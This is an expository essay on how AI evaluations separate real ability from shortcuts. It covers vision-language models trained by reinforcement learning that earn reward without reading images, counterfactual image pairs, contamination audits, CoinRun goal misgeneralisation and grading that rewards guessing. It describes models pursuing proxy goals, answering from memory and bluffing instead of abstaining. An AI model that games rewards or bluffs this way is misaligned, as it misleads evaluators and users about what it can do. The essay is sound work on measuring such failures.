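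Results from Xiang and colleagues fit this account. They wrote each physics problem in four versions, from text only to a single image containing everything. Training a model on real images raised its accuracy from 9.9% to 18.3% on the text-only version and from 6.4% to 10.8% on the image-only version. Training on black images instead raised the two scores to 20.9% and 13.0%. The gap widened in both cases, which Xiang and colleagues take as a sign that training did not improve the model's use of images. A gap in points tends to widen when both scores rise, so the ratio is a fairer comparison. Image-only accuracy was 65% of text-only accuracy before training, 59% after training on real images and 62% after training on black ones. By either measure, training improved the model's physics but not its reading of diagrams.

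In the geometry experiment, the gain from learning from images is 0.113. Even this may overstate how much the model's vision improved, because a model that can see the diagrams answers correctly more often during training and so also gets more rewarded practice at geometry.

Removing the images from a test can't show where a skill came from, however much the score drops. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, reports that GPT-6-astra scored 53.6% on its 522 tasks with the images and other media and 6.6% without them. The model clearly uses them, but finding out whether its reinforcement learning taught it to do so would take a second training run without images.

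*Thinking with Deltas* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a trained model depends less on images at test than Zhang and colleagues found. Its trained 7B model's average fell only from 62.0% to 59.8% when black or white images replaced the real ones. Zhang and colleagues started from the same model and saw a fall from 53.5% to 30.7% on an overlapping set of benchmarks. The small drop is also hard to reconcile with another result in *Thinking with Deltas*, where hiding only parts of each image lowered an untrained 7B model's score by 15.4 points.

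### Three operations and a test that blind answers cannot pass

A geometry score depends on many skills besides reading a diagram, so Ye and colleagues built tests of narrower skills. They distinguish three operations by how much information the question provides. In cued readout, a mark shows where the target is, and the model only has to read its value. In grounding, or find-and-bind, the question names a point, and the model has to locate it and read its coordinate. In discovery, the question gives only a relation, such as "the lowest point", and the model has to work out which point that is before reading anything.

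One of the scenes is a plot of eight labelled points, the lowest of which is K8 at (−1, −1). The discovery question asks for the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate. The grounding question names K8, and the cued version also adds an arrow. The answer to all three is −1, so a difference in accuracy between them reflects the help that the question gives.

The scene also has a counterfactual twin, a second image that differs in one fact. K8 moves to (6, −1), the other points stay where they are, and the question doesn't change. K8 is still the lowest point, but the right answer is now 6. A model scores on the pair only if it answers both images correctly:

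$$\text{PairAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} C_{j,a}\,C_{j,b}$$

where $C_{j,a}$ and $C_{j,b}$ are 1 if the model is right about the first and second image of pair $j$, and 0 otherwise. A model that ignores the image receives the same input twice, so it gives the same answer twice. If it answers −1 both times, it is right about the first image and wrong about the second, and the product is 0. No single answer is right for both, so its pair accuracy must be exactly zero. Ordinary accuracy would have given it 50% on this pair. (The proof assumes that the model always gives the same response to the same input. One that chose between −1 and 6 by coin flip would get both right a quarter of the time.)

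Ye and colleagues tested cued readout on 300 such pairs and grounding on 600, with real images throughout. In the 3B model, geometry training raised cued readout by 0.143 with real diagrams and by 0.138 with grey canvases. Grounding rose by 0.018 with real diagrams, too little to distinguish from zero, and fell by 0.028 with grey canvases. So a model whose benchmark accuracy had more than doubled was hardly better at finding a named point. The 7B model improved slightly at grounding when trained with real diagrams, by 0.035 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.058), while the grey-trained model's change of 0.012 could be due to chance.

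*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026), a separate analysis, found a similar split using other measures. Average accuracy on four visual reasoning benchmarks rose at every training stage, but separate scores for vision and for text-only reasoning did not rise steadily.

### A higher score and a weaker skill

Longer training made the mismatch worse. Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model for 400 steps on real diagrams, in two independent runs. This time they also trained the vision encoder, which converts an image into a form the language model can use.

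| Training steps | Benchmark accuracy (run 1 / run 2) | Grounding pair accuracy (run 1 / run 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.175 / 0.175 | 0.455 / 0.455 |
| 100 | 0.431 / 0.428 | 0.477 / 0.465 |
| 200 | 0.483 / 0.496 | 0.450 / 0.447 |
| 400 | 0.436 / 0.453 | 0.407 / 0.413 |

By the end, benchmark accuracy had risen to about two and a half times its starting value, while grounding had fallen by four to five points. In the first run, benchmark accuracy was almost the same at step 400 as at step 100, but the answers to 137 of the 601 questions had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, for a net gain of three correct answers.

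The cause is uncertain, because these runs differed from the 100-step experiment in the length of training, the treatment of the vision encoder, the selection of questions and the reward code. The images can't be the only cause, since the 3B models trained for 100 steps on grey canvases also lost 45 to 51 pairs each that the untrained model had solved. On 40 images, all three of those runs gave a wrong answer, and on 39 of them it was the same wrong answer. The most common mistake was to answer 1 when the right answer was −1. A model that drops minus signs will fail a grounding test even if it finds the right point, so part of the apparent loss in these runs may be a loss in the ability to read numbers.

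### Questions that require looking

If a model can earn the reward without looking, training gives it little reason to learn to look. Ye and colleagues therefore built training questions with two properties: a correct answer requires the image, and the model sometimes succeeds. The second matters because GRPO compares responses to the same question. If a model is right with probability $p$, the chance that five responses include both a right and a wrong answer is

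$$1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5$$

which is 94% at $p = 0.5$ but only 1.5% at $p = 0.003$. When all five are right or all five are wrong, correctness gives the algorithm nothing to compare.

The experiment used generated plots of 8 or 12 points, a twin of each plot, and two questions: the discovery question and a simpler one about which labelled point fits the relation. This gave 2,880 training prompts. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for the required format. The vision encoder stayed fixed. Without the images, the untrained 7B model was right on 133 of 46,080 attempts, or 0.3%.

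The main test used plots of 20 points, more than in any training plot. Discovery accuracy rose from 0.425 to 0.740 after 30 training steps and to 0.875 after 100. The training reward would have been a poor guide to this progress because it passed 0.97 by step 13, while discovery accuracy on a separate set of plots was still improving at step 75.

Two controls with grey canvases tested whether the trained model used the test images and whether it had learned from the training images. When grey canvases replaced the test images, the trained model got 0 of 200 discovery questions right. Discovery accuracy counts single answers, so the proof about pairs doesn't guarantee this zero. The model scored zero because it fell back on the answer 0, which was never a correct coordinate. On a larger set of plots, every model, including the untrained one, got 7 to 8% right without the image. In the second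 control, grey canvases replaced the training images. After 30 steps, the grey-trained model scored 0.385 with real test images, slightly below the untrained model. Across four seeds, training with real images beat training with grey canvases by 0.354 on average and by at least 0.335 each time.

### Equal rewards, unequal learning

The grey-canvas comparison is weakened as evidence that equal rewards can teach different skills because the two models didn't earn equal rewards. The grey-trained model had no image and almost no way to guess, so it rarely got an answer right and had little to learn from. Ye and colleagues therefore kept the images and added a shortcut. Each training prompt included a caption of the image, written by a larger model that had not seen the question. From the caption alone, the untrained model could answer 58% of discovery questions about 8-point plots and 44.5% of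 those about 12-point plots.

| Training prompts contained | Share of training answers correct at step 30 | Discovery with the image alone |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.97–0.99 | 0.748 |
| Image and caption | 0.97–0.99 | 0.545 |
| Grey canvas | 0.02–0.05 | 0.395 |

The untrained model scored 0.425 on discovery. Across three seeds, the models trained with captions ended training with about the same reward as those trained on images alone, but their discovery scores rose by 0.120 instead of 0.323. Every captioned run scored lower on discovery than every image-only run. The captioned models weren't used to working without captions, as the test required, but that doesn't explain the difference, because adding captions to the test raised their scores to no more than 0.655, still below the image-only models.

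The training objective is underidentified with captioned prompts, since a model could earn full reward by reading the text, by looking at the image, or by doing some of each. The result suggests that the models learned a mixture of the two. They did learn something about looking, as their gain of 0.120 appeared with the image alone and in all three seeds. But a reward based only on the final answer can't favour that skill over reading. *ASTERISM* (2026), a study of questions about several images, points out that GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, so it doesn't distinguish an answer that combines the images from one that the model read off a single image. It also doesn't distinguish an answer taken from a caption from one taken from the image.

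### How far the skill extends, and what it costs

Discovery training also improved skills that the training questions never tested directly. On the 20-point plots, cued readout rose from 0.610 to 0.890 and grounding from 0.620 to 0.950. Pair accuracy on the 600 grounding pairs, which Ye and colleagues had built before the training questions, rose from 0.768 to 0.948. All of these tests use coordinate plots. On marked plots and tables drawn in other formats, scores changed by at most 0.053, but the table task had almost no room to improve because the untrained model already scored 0.993. The 3B model also learned discovery, but both models belong to the same family, and nobody has repeated the experiment with photographs.

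Other work suggests that models can learn more from images than the geometry experiment implies. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) compared accuracy on diagrams with accuracy on text descriptions of the same information. In models that already had strong training on text, reinforcement learning with images mainly improved perception. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that RLVR on synthetic spatial tasks let models solve problems for which the starting model found essentially no valid solutions, and that the skills carried over to map-reading benchmarks. Both results are compatible with Ye and colleagues' explanation, because a model has more to gain from using the image when it already reasons well or can't solve the task from text.

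Training only on the constructed questions had a drawback. Ye and colleagues mixed them with ViRL39K, a public collection of ordinary questions about images, in different proportions and trained the 7B model for 30 steps on each mixture.

| Constructed share of training questions | Discovery, 20-point plots | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.470 | 0.509 |
| None | 0.460 | 0.548 |
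| One third | 0.745 | 0.519 |
| Two thirds | 0.740 | 0.522 |
| All | 0.800 | 0.419 |

The discovery scores come from the development plots, on which the untrained model did slightly better than on the main test plots. Of the four trained models, the one with the highest accuracy on ordinary questions was the worst at discovery, and the one with the lowest accuracy was the best. Each row for a trained model is a single run, so the order of the two middle mixtures means little, but the jump from no constructed questions to one third is far larger than the differences between seeds in the main experiment.

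The low score of 0.419 combines different results on two question formats. On multiple-choice questions, the model trained only on constructed data fell from 0.640 to 0.325, while on questions with numerical or free-text answers it stayed within 0.05 of the other trained models. The constructed questions were never multiple-choice, so the model may have become worse at that format without losing much of its ability to interpret the images. It also fell from 0.682 to 0.532 on MathVista, a visual mathematics benchmark that mixes the two formats, and from 0.536 to 0.457 on BLINK, a perception benchmark that uses only multiple-choice questions. Training on the one-third mixture avoided these losses and kept more than 80% of the discovery gain.

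## Randomising the test to break learned correlations

Ye and colleagues trained their own models, so they could show that captions displaced some of the learning from images. Most evaluators receive a finished model and can change only the test. They can still separate the target ability from a shortcut if the test has enough conflict items, which randomising the test distribution provides.

An evaluator first lists the rival explanations of a high score. On the reading test where the longest option was usually right, the model might understand the passage, or it might pick the longest option. The evaluator next identifies the feature that makes both explanations predict a high score, which here is the length of the right option. The evaluator then varies that feature independently of the right answer, for instance by padding or trimming the options so that a coin flip decides whether the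 right one is the longest, and finally reports accuracy separately for each condition. The twin images in the previous section use the same design.

Assigning the feature by coin flip makes the aligned and conflict items equally hard on average, apart from any effect of the feature itself. If an evaluator instead collected existing questions whose right option happens to be short, those questions might also be harder for some other reason.

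### Recovering two abilities from two scores

Let $A_1$ be a model's accuracy on aligned items and $A_0$ its accuracy on conflict items. In the two-route model described earlier, $A_0 = t$ and $A_1 = t + (1-t)s$. Solving for the target ability $t$ and the shortcut $s$ gives

$$t = A_0 \qquad\qquad s = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

A model that scores 0.8 on aligned items and 0.2 on conflict items has $t = 0.2$ and $s = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75$.

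If half the items are of each kind and the evaluator reports only the average, this model scores 0.50. A model with $t = 0.5$ and no shortcut also averages 0.50, because it scores 0.50 in both conditions. Randomising the test therefore removes the ambiguity only if the evaluator reports the conditions separately.

Estimating two quantities also takes more data than estimating one. With 50 items in each condition, the 95% margins of error for the first model are about ±0.11 for $t$ and ±0.14 for $s$. With 500 items in each, they shrink to about ±0.04 and ±0.05.

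The formulas assume that the model uses the shortcut only when the target ability fails. If the shortcut takes priority instead, the solution is $s = A_1 - A_0$ and $t = A_0/(1-s)$. With $A_1 = 0.80$ and $A_0 = 0.05$, this gives $t = 0.2$ and $s = 0.75$, whereas the original formulas give $t = 0.05$ and $s = 0.79$. Adding a third condition of neutral items, for which the shortcut suggests no answer, can show which version applies, because both versions predict an accuracy of $t$ on these items. If a model scores 0.20 on neutral items and 0.05 on conflict items, it has the target ability but the shortcut is overriding it.

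### A coin that was always on the right

In the best-known experiment of this kind, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 levels of the game CoinRun. An agent starts at the left of each level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going to the coin and going right earned the same reward. In the test, the researchers put the coin in a random accessible place. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies.

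Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent remains competent but pursues a goal other than the one the reward was meant to teach. They counted it separately from failures of skill, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, whereas a single success rate would have combined the two.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the researchers measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even agents that had never seen a randomly placed coin in training missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one, so the coin may have influenced them, though probably only slightly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained in the default way earned nearly the same average reward over 1,000 episodes whether the coin was visible or not.

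Randomising some of the training levels largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when only 2% of the levels had randomly placed coins, and more randomisation helped further. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, spreading the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But a little variety doesn't always work. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach cheese in the upper right corner, then enlarged the region in which the cheese could appear. The agent kept using location as a shortcut until the region was quite large.

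In another maze experiment, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which exclude cases where the red line blocked the way. Neither choice is correct, because the training reward never distinguished colour from shape, so the test measured which feature the agent had learned to follow.

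Moving the coin also left it unclear whether an agent that ran to the end of a level was going right or heading for the wall that had always stood next to the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent went straight through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. The training algorithm also produces a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. Its estimates were highest just before the wall and did not discernibly depend on the presence of a coin, so the critic had learned a different shortcut from the one that guided the agent's movement.

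### Why 59% of the coins is not a pass

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, where it got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right, without any input from the screen, got the coin in 55.50% of levels, so the agent's score alone is weak evidence that it aims for the coin.

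With so many levels, the gap of 3.63 points is much too large to be chance. It still needn't have anything to do with the coin, because the trained agent avoids monsters and lava and so survives to pass more coins. Armstrong and colleagues watched it play and saw it jump repeatedly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. An invisible coin makes a better control than a blind program, since it leaves the agent's skill at surviving unchanged. (The figures can't be compared directly with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.)

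The paper's purpose is to present a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI, which raised the success rate to 71.70%. The algorithm compared unrewarded images from 50 of the randomised levels with the training levels and produced two candidate goals, and a person then chose between them. In effect, this uses the randomised design for training, because levels that separate the two goals reveal the ambiguity and the person's choice resolves it.

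### Regenerating the questions

A language model that has seen a benchmark question before can use memory as a shortcut. The original question is an aligned item because the remembered answer is correct. Changing the numbers so that this answer is wrong turns the question into a conflict item.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) randomised questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They turned 100 questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 parallel tests. For 21 of 25 models, accuracy on the original questions was above the centre of the scores on the parallel tests, often by more than one standard deviation. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did. They suggested that some test questions might have leaked into training data. They also hypothesised that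 the models of the time copied reasoning steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

Later tests have changed more than names and numbers, and each kind of change rules out a different use of memory.

| Change to the question | Shortcut that should now fail | Shortcut that may still work |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | Recalling the exact text | Recalling the answer from the story or the numbers |
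| New numbers | Recalling the answer | Recalling the steps for that question |
| New story, same numbers and answer | Recognising the story | Recalling the answer that went with those numbers |

*VAR-MATH* (2025), for instance, turns problems from the AMC and AIME mathematics competitions into templates and scores consistency across several versions of each problem. This prevents a model from earning credit by remembering one version. Like Reliable@$k$, the score also falls when a model makes occasional slips.

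*MGSM-Pro* (2026) applies similar changes to grade-school problems in several languages. Changing names lowered accuracy only slightly, but changing numbers and adding irrelevant context lowered it by at least 6.5 points for every model except the best one, Gemini 3.0 Pro.

In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave GSM8K problems new stories but kept the numbers and the answer. For example, a plague infecting people might become a rumour spreading among them. Accuracy fell by 2.6 to 6.8 points in the 14 model configurations they tested, while plain paraphrasing changed it by +1.0 to −2.5 points. On the older GSM-Symbolic variants, GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting lost only 1.3 points. That small loss doesn't fit the broad conclusion Mirzadeh and colleagues drew about language models, but the results with new stories show that recent models were still somewhat sensitive to how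 a problem is presented.

When a model scores near the maximum, even a small drop in accuracy can reflect considerable use of memory. Suppose a model scores 95% on the original questions and 92% on renumbered ones of equal difficulty. The recovery formula gives $s = 0.03/0.08 = 0.375$, so the model answers from memory more than a third of the questions it can't otherwise solve. This estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.16 to 0.59 for 1,000 separate questions of each kind.

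### Variants before and after training

Regenerated questions can also show what a round of training changed. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, tested models on 100 competition problems, using the original text, three paraphrases, three renumbered versions and five translations of each. They counted a problem as solved if any of 224 attempts across these versions succeeded. On 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME papers, the Qwen3-8B base model solved 55% and the released model 90%. This counts against the view that later training only makes existing solutions more likely, at least at 224 attempts. However, the released model had learned by imitating larger models. In the one case of reinforcement learning that Li and colleagues examined, DeepSeek-Math, the trained model did no better at 224 attempts than a version they had trained by imitation alone.

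They also measured fragility. Of the problems a model solved in at least one of the three paraphrases, this is the share it failed in at least one other. Fragility fell from 40% in the Qwen3-8B base model to 3% in the released one, and from 51% to 6% in the 4B models. In DeepSeek-Math, it was 77% for the base model, 54% after imitation and 56% in the model trained by reinforcement learning.

Li and colleagues interpret the Qwen3 figures as a gain in robustness to wording, but a higher success rate would lower fragility by itself. The models had 16 attempts at each paraphrase. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, whatever the wording, its expected fragility is 81%. If the chance is 30%, its expected fragility is 1%. To isolate the effect of wording, the measure would need to correct for the success rate.

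### When the new version is harder

A fall in accuracy on new versions is evidence of a shortcut only if the new versions are as hard as the originals. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that GSM-Symbolic does not meet this condition, because its numbers tend to be larger than those in the originals. This weakens the finding about 21 of 25 models. All 25 answered the same 100 original questions, so if those questions are slightly easier, nearly every model will do better on them.

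Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the open-weight models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Their analysis let difficulty vary by template, since 50 versions of one question aren't 50 independent pieces of evidence. Accuracy changed significantly in only 8 models, and in half of these the effect disappeared after accounting for the size of the numbers. Accuracy may also have fallen in the other models, since a drop of a few points is hard to detect with only 100 original questions.

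The remaining failures had different causes. For the small model phi-2, the fall in accuracy disappeared when the model wrote Python code for a computer to run, which suggests that the difficulty was arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues argue that such errors shouldn't count as failures of reasoning. That is a decision about what the construct includes. For two other models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, they found no explanation except reliance on patterns from the training data.

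The way researchers select new versions can also make a test harder. Singh and colleagues tested each candidate question on three other language models. When all three solved a question, it stayed in the main test only if its similarity to the original was in a middle range. The strictest setting removed every question that all three solved, and the average relative fall in accuracy then reached about 28%. Applying the same filter to the original questions would have lowered accuracy too, so part of the fall probably comes from the selection. This selection doesn't affect the much smaller falls with plain paraphrases.

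Some new versions are wrong. *FormInv* (2026), which compares the answers of several models to catch mistakes in paraphrases, found that seven of 15 audited paraphrases of one type (47%) had changed the meaning. This is a small sample from one dataset, but even a low error rate matters when the effect of interest is a few points. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of the new versions, a perfect model will appear to lose five points.

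A control group helps with all of these problems. Suppose a model that can't have seen the original questions scores 4 points lower on the new versions, and a suspect model scores 10 points lower. If the change in difficulty affects both equally, about 6 points of the suspect model's drop come from familiarity with the originals. The direction of the score changes also helps identify their cause. *The Wording Effect* (2026), which tested eight models on reworded questions from three benchmarks, reports that accuracy drifted both up and down. This suggests that familiarity with the original text isn't the only cause, since rewording should then mostly lower accuracy.

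### How much of a score is familiarity?

Contamination audits try to measure how much a model gains from having seen test questions. A simple version, like the earlier test of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gives a model only part of each question. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that Qwen3 models answered many truncated questions from the older MATH-500 and AMC 2023 sets but almost none from AIME 2025. Familiarity with the older questions is a natural explanation, but the AIME questions are also harder. A clean comparison would use old and new questions that the model solves equally often when given the full text.

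Most audits compare original and reworded questions. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested six models on 100 MMLU questions and found that scores fell by an average of 7.0 points when the questions described their subjects indirectly instead of naming them. This average is a poor guide to any one model. GPT-4o's score didn't fall, but GPT-4o had written the new versions. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the original questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing. For a model known for its reasoning, that suggests a fault in how the experiment collected its answers.

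Reddy and Karmakar also estimate that contamination added about 4 points to MMLU accuracy. They multiplied accuracy by the share of questions found online and by a fixed factor of 0.4, so they didn't measure the models' gain directly. In another experiment, they flagged 72.5% of questions as memorised, partly because models could fill in a word missing from the question. But language models can often guess a missing word from context, so many of those questions may have been new to them.

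Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, tested whether accuracy rises when questions are damaged. They had a model produce several copies of each question with information deleted and noise added, then answer from the combined copies. For comparison, it answered from one copy meant to be complete. Several models did better with the damaged copies, which the researchers attribute to fragments that reactivate memories of the test. A more ordinary explanation is that the model read the whole question each time it wrote a copy, so several copies gave it several chances to pass on something useful. The experiment also used only 100 questions.

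Audits are more convincing when researchers know what the models were trained on. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) calibrates its comparison of original and paraphrased questions on 74 models with known training data. Some had trained on the test questions, some on paraphrases of them, and some only on the legitimate training questions. In 47 public models, the same method showed that contamination raised absolute scores but rarely changed the ranking. This matches the earlier case in which training adds about the same amount to every model's shortcut score.

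Paraphrase audits also miss part of the effect, because a model that has seen a question may do better on its paraphrase too. If leaked questions raise accuracy by 20 points on the originals and 14 on the paraphrases, the audit detects only the 6-point difference. *CleanScore* (2026) checked this by deliberately exposing models to test questions, and the audit again detected only the difference, which was about 6 points. Finding no difference therefore limits how much a model could have gained from the exact wording, but is much weaker evidence about its total gain from contamination.

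### Shortcuts that nobody listed

Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that a benchmark is inadequate if a system without the target mechanism can satisfy it. The benchmark must therefore include conditions in which such systems fail, which is also the reason for randomising a test. CoinRun levels with the coin at the end provide no such condition, and neither do many levels with a randomly placed coin, because an agent that only runs right can still hit the coin.

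Kalaitzidis applies the requirement to a proposal for measuring autonomous learning by how many trials a system needs to learn a task. A system could do well on that measure because of its earlier training, without learning from feedback during the test. He would therefore cut off the feedback and see whether performance changes. Kalaitzidis says it would count against his approach if ordinary benchmarks predicted behaviour in new conditions as well as tests designed around a mechanism do.

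No finite test can meet the requirement literally, since a table of the right answers would pass any such test. An evaluator can meet it only for a list of named rivals. Adding rivals to the list takes fewer items than it may seem. Ten features with two settings each have 1,024 combinations, but if a separate coin flip sets each feature in each of 1,000 items, each feature will be on in about 500 items and off in about 500, so the same items can test all ten.

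Features that nobody thought to vary are a harder problem. Shah and colleagues point out that developers often fail to include the relevant variety even in image classification, and that countless facts about the world stay fixed throughout training. If an unlisted shortcut still works on the conflict items, $A_0$ includes the points gained by using it, and $t$ is only an upper limit on the target ability. A high $A_0$ therefore rules out heavy reliance on the shortcut the evaluator varied, but not on others.

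A randomised test can also lose its value after release. Singh and colleagues warn that models can memorise published variants, so their system writes new ones for every run. New numbers aren't enough if the templates stay the same, because a model could learn one formula for each of 100 templates and solve every version without being able to solve a new kind of problem. *DVD* (2026) studies how to detect training on such variants. In one example, a problem about five numbers that add up to 8 becomes one about five numbers that add up to 10, with different letters. Such small changes can lower the probability that the model assigns to the text, which weakens detectors that rely on that probability.

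But training on varied questions can teach the intended ability, as varied training in CoinRun taught the agent to go to the coin. To find out whether a model trained on a generator learned a general method or a set of templates, an evaluator can keep some templates private from the start and compare the model's accuracy on the private and public ones.

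## Recording more than the answer

Instead of randomising the questions, an evaluator can keep them the same and record more about each response, such as the model's confidence, whether it declines to answer, which pages it opens, and the reasoning it writes down. Each separately recorded kind of output is a response channel. Accuracy alone gives one equation for several unknown abilities. A second channel can add another equation, unless the same shortcut drives both accuracy and that channel.

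### Two judges with the same accuracy

Signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted from work on radar, separates the ability to tell two things apart from a preference for one response. Suppose a model has to judge whether proposed solutions to maths problems are correct. Its hit rate $H$ is the share of correct solutions it accepts, and its false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of incorrect solutions it accepts. The theory assumes that each solution gives the model some amount of evidence, and that the model accepts the solution if the evidence exceeds a threshold. In the standard version, the evidence follows a normal distribution for correct solutions and another one, with a lower mean and the same spread, for incorrect solutions. Then

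$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z(x)$ is the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion $x$ of the area below it, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.8) = 0.84$. The sensitivity $d'$ is the distance between the two distributions in standard deviations. The criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a negative value means that the judge accepts too readily.

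| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Judge B | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 2.36 | −0.87 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of incorrect solutions rejected. It is 0.80 for both judges, although B is much better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. With a neutral threshold, B would score 0.88. Telling B to be stricter might be enough, whereas A would have to get better at checking mathematics.

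Ordinary accuracy would also depend on the share of correct solutions in the test. B scores 94% if 90% of the solutions are correct but 66% if only 10% are, while A scores 80% in both cases.

The calculation assumes that the two distributions have equal spread. If they don't, $d'$ changes with the threshold, so it can't be used to compare a strict judge with a lenient one. Confidence ratings help because each level acts as a separate threshold with its own hit and false-alarm rates, so an evaluator can check whether one value of $d'$ fits them all.

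### When the second channel repeats the first

Separate hit and false-alarm rates help because they respond differently to sensitivity and criterion, a property that other pairs of measurements lack. The earlier two-route model, with probabilities $t$ for the target ability and $s$ for the shortcut, provides an example if it abstains whenever neither route produces an answer.

| Per 100 items | Aligned items: right / wrong / abstained | Conflict items: right / wrong / abstained |
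|---|---|---|
| $t = 0.8$, $s = 0$ | 80 / 0 / 20 | 80 / 0 / 20 |
| $t = 0.2$, $s = 0.75$ | 80 / 0 / 20 | 20 / 60 / 20 |
| $t = 0.2$, $s = 0$ | 20 / 0 / 80 | 20 / 0 / 80 |

On aligned items, the first two models are indistinguishable even with abstentions recorded. On conflict items, the second and third models have the same accuracy, but abstentions show that one uses the shortcut and the other can't do the task. Recording abstentions is therefore more useful on a randomised test than on an ordinary one.

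Confidence works in a similar way. Suppose a model is always confident when it uses the target ability, and is confident with probability $u$ when it uses the shortcut. On aligned items, its accuracy $a$ and its share of confident answers $h$ are

$$a = t + (1-t)s \qquad\qquad h = t + (1-t)s\,u$$

If $u = 1$, the second equation is the same as the first. If $u = 0$, it gives $t$ directly. For anything in between, the channel has brought its own unknown with it, and the evaluator has to estimate $u$ somewhere else. Conflict items are one place to do so, because the shortcut causes the errors there. If the model is confident in half of those errors, then $u = 0.5$, and scores of $a = 0.80$ and $h = 0.50$ on aligned items give

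$$t = \frac{h - ua}{1 - u} = \frac{0.50 - 0.40}{0.50} = 0.20$$

This assumes that a model using the shortcut is equally confident on aligned and conflict items. That may be false if the model becomes less confident when the shortcut and the rest of the question point to different answers.

### Abstention and the price of a wrong answer

Most benchmarks discourage abstention. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. Training or selecting models by such scores therefore favors bluffing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed influential leaderboards and found only one evaluation, WildBench, that gave even slight credit for expressing uncertainty. *On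 the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument and lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and HLE among the widely cited tests with right-or-wrong grading.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $p$ in the instructions and deducting $p/(1-p)$ points for each wrong answer, with 0 for abstaining. A model whose answer has a probability $q$ of being right then expects

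$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

points from answering, which is positive exactly when $q > p$. At $p = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points.

Suppose one model answers every question on a 100-question test and gets 60 right and 40 wrong, while a second gets 55 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 35. The first has the higher accuracy, 60% to 55%. With the penalty of three points per wrong answer, the first scores $60 - 3 \times 40 = -60$ and the second scores $55 - 3 \times 10 = +25$. The second model also leads under milder penalties, as long as the threshold is above one in seven.

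Some human exams have long used a milder version. On a test with four options, deducting one third of a point for each wrong answer makes a blind guess worth nothing on average, which is the formula with $p = 1/4$. With this deduction, the first model scores 46.7 points and the second 51.7. For a model that answers every question, this method is equivalent to the earlier correction for chance, and a shortcut undermines it in the same way.

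The incentive argument is sound for a model that maximises its expected score, but it doesn't establish that grading causes most false answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that some errors are unavoidable however answers are graded, and that evaluation makes the problem worse.

The penalised score is still one number, so different patterns of answers can produce the same score. A model that gets 25 questions right and abstains on the other 75 also earns +25. Evaluators should therefore publish the counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, whatever the scoring rule. The choice of threshold can also change which model scores higher. At $p = 0.1$, the model that answers everything is slightly ahead. A medical service and a brainstorming tool would reasonably choose different thresholds.

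Penalties also magnify grading errors. Kalai and colleagues note that the language models that often serve as graders make mistakes, even in mathematics. At $p = 0.75$, a grader that rejects a right answer costs the model 4 points instead of 1. Five such mistakes would reduce the second model's score from +25 to +5. (Abstaining for lack of knowledge is also different from refusing a request that the model could fulfil, and a careless grader may count them together.)

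### Calibrated confidence in a shortcut

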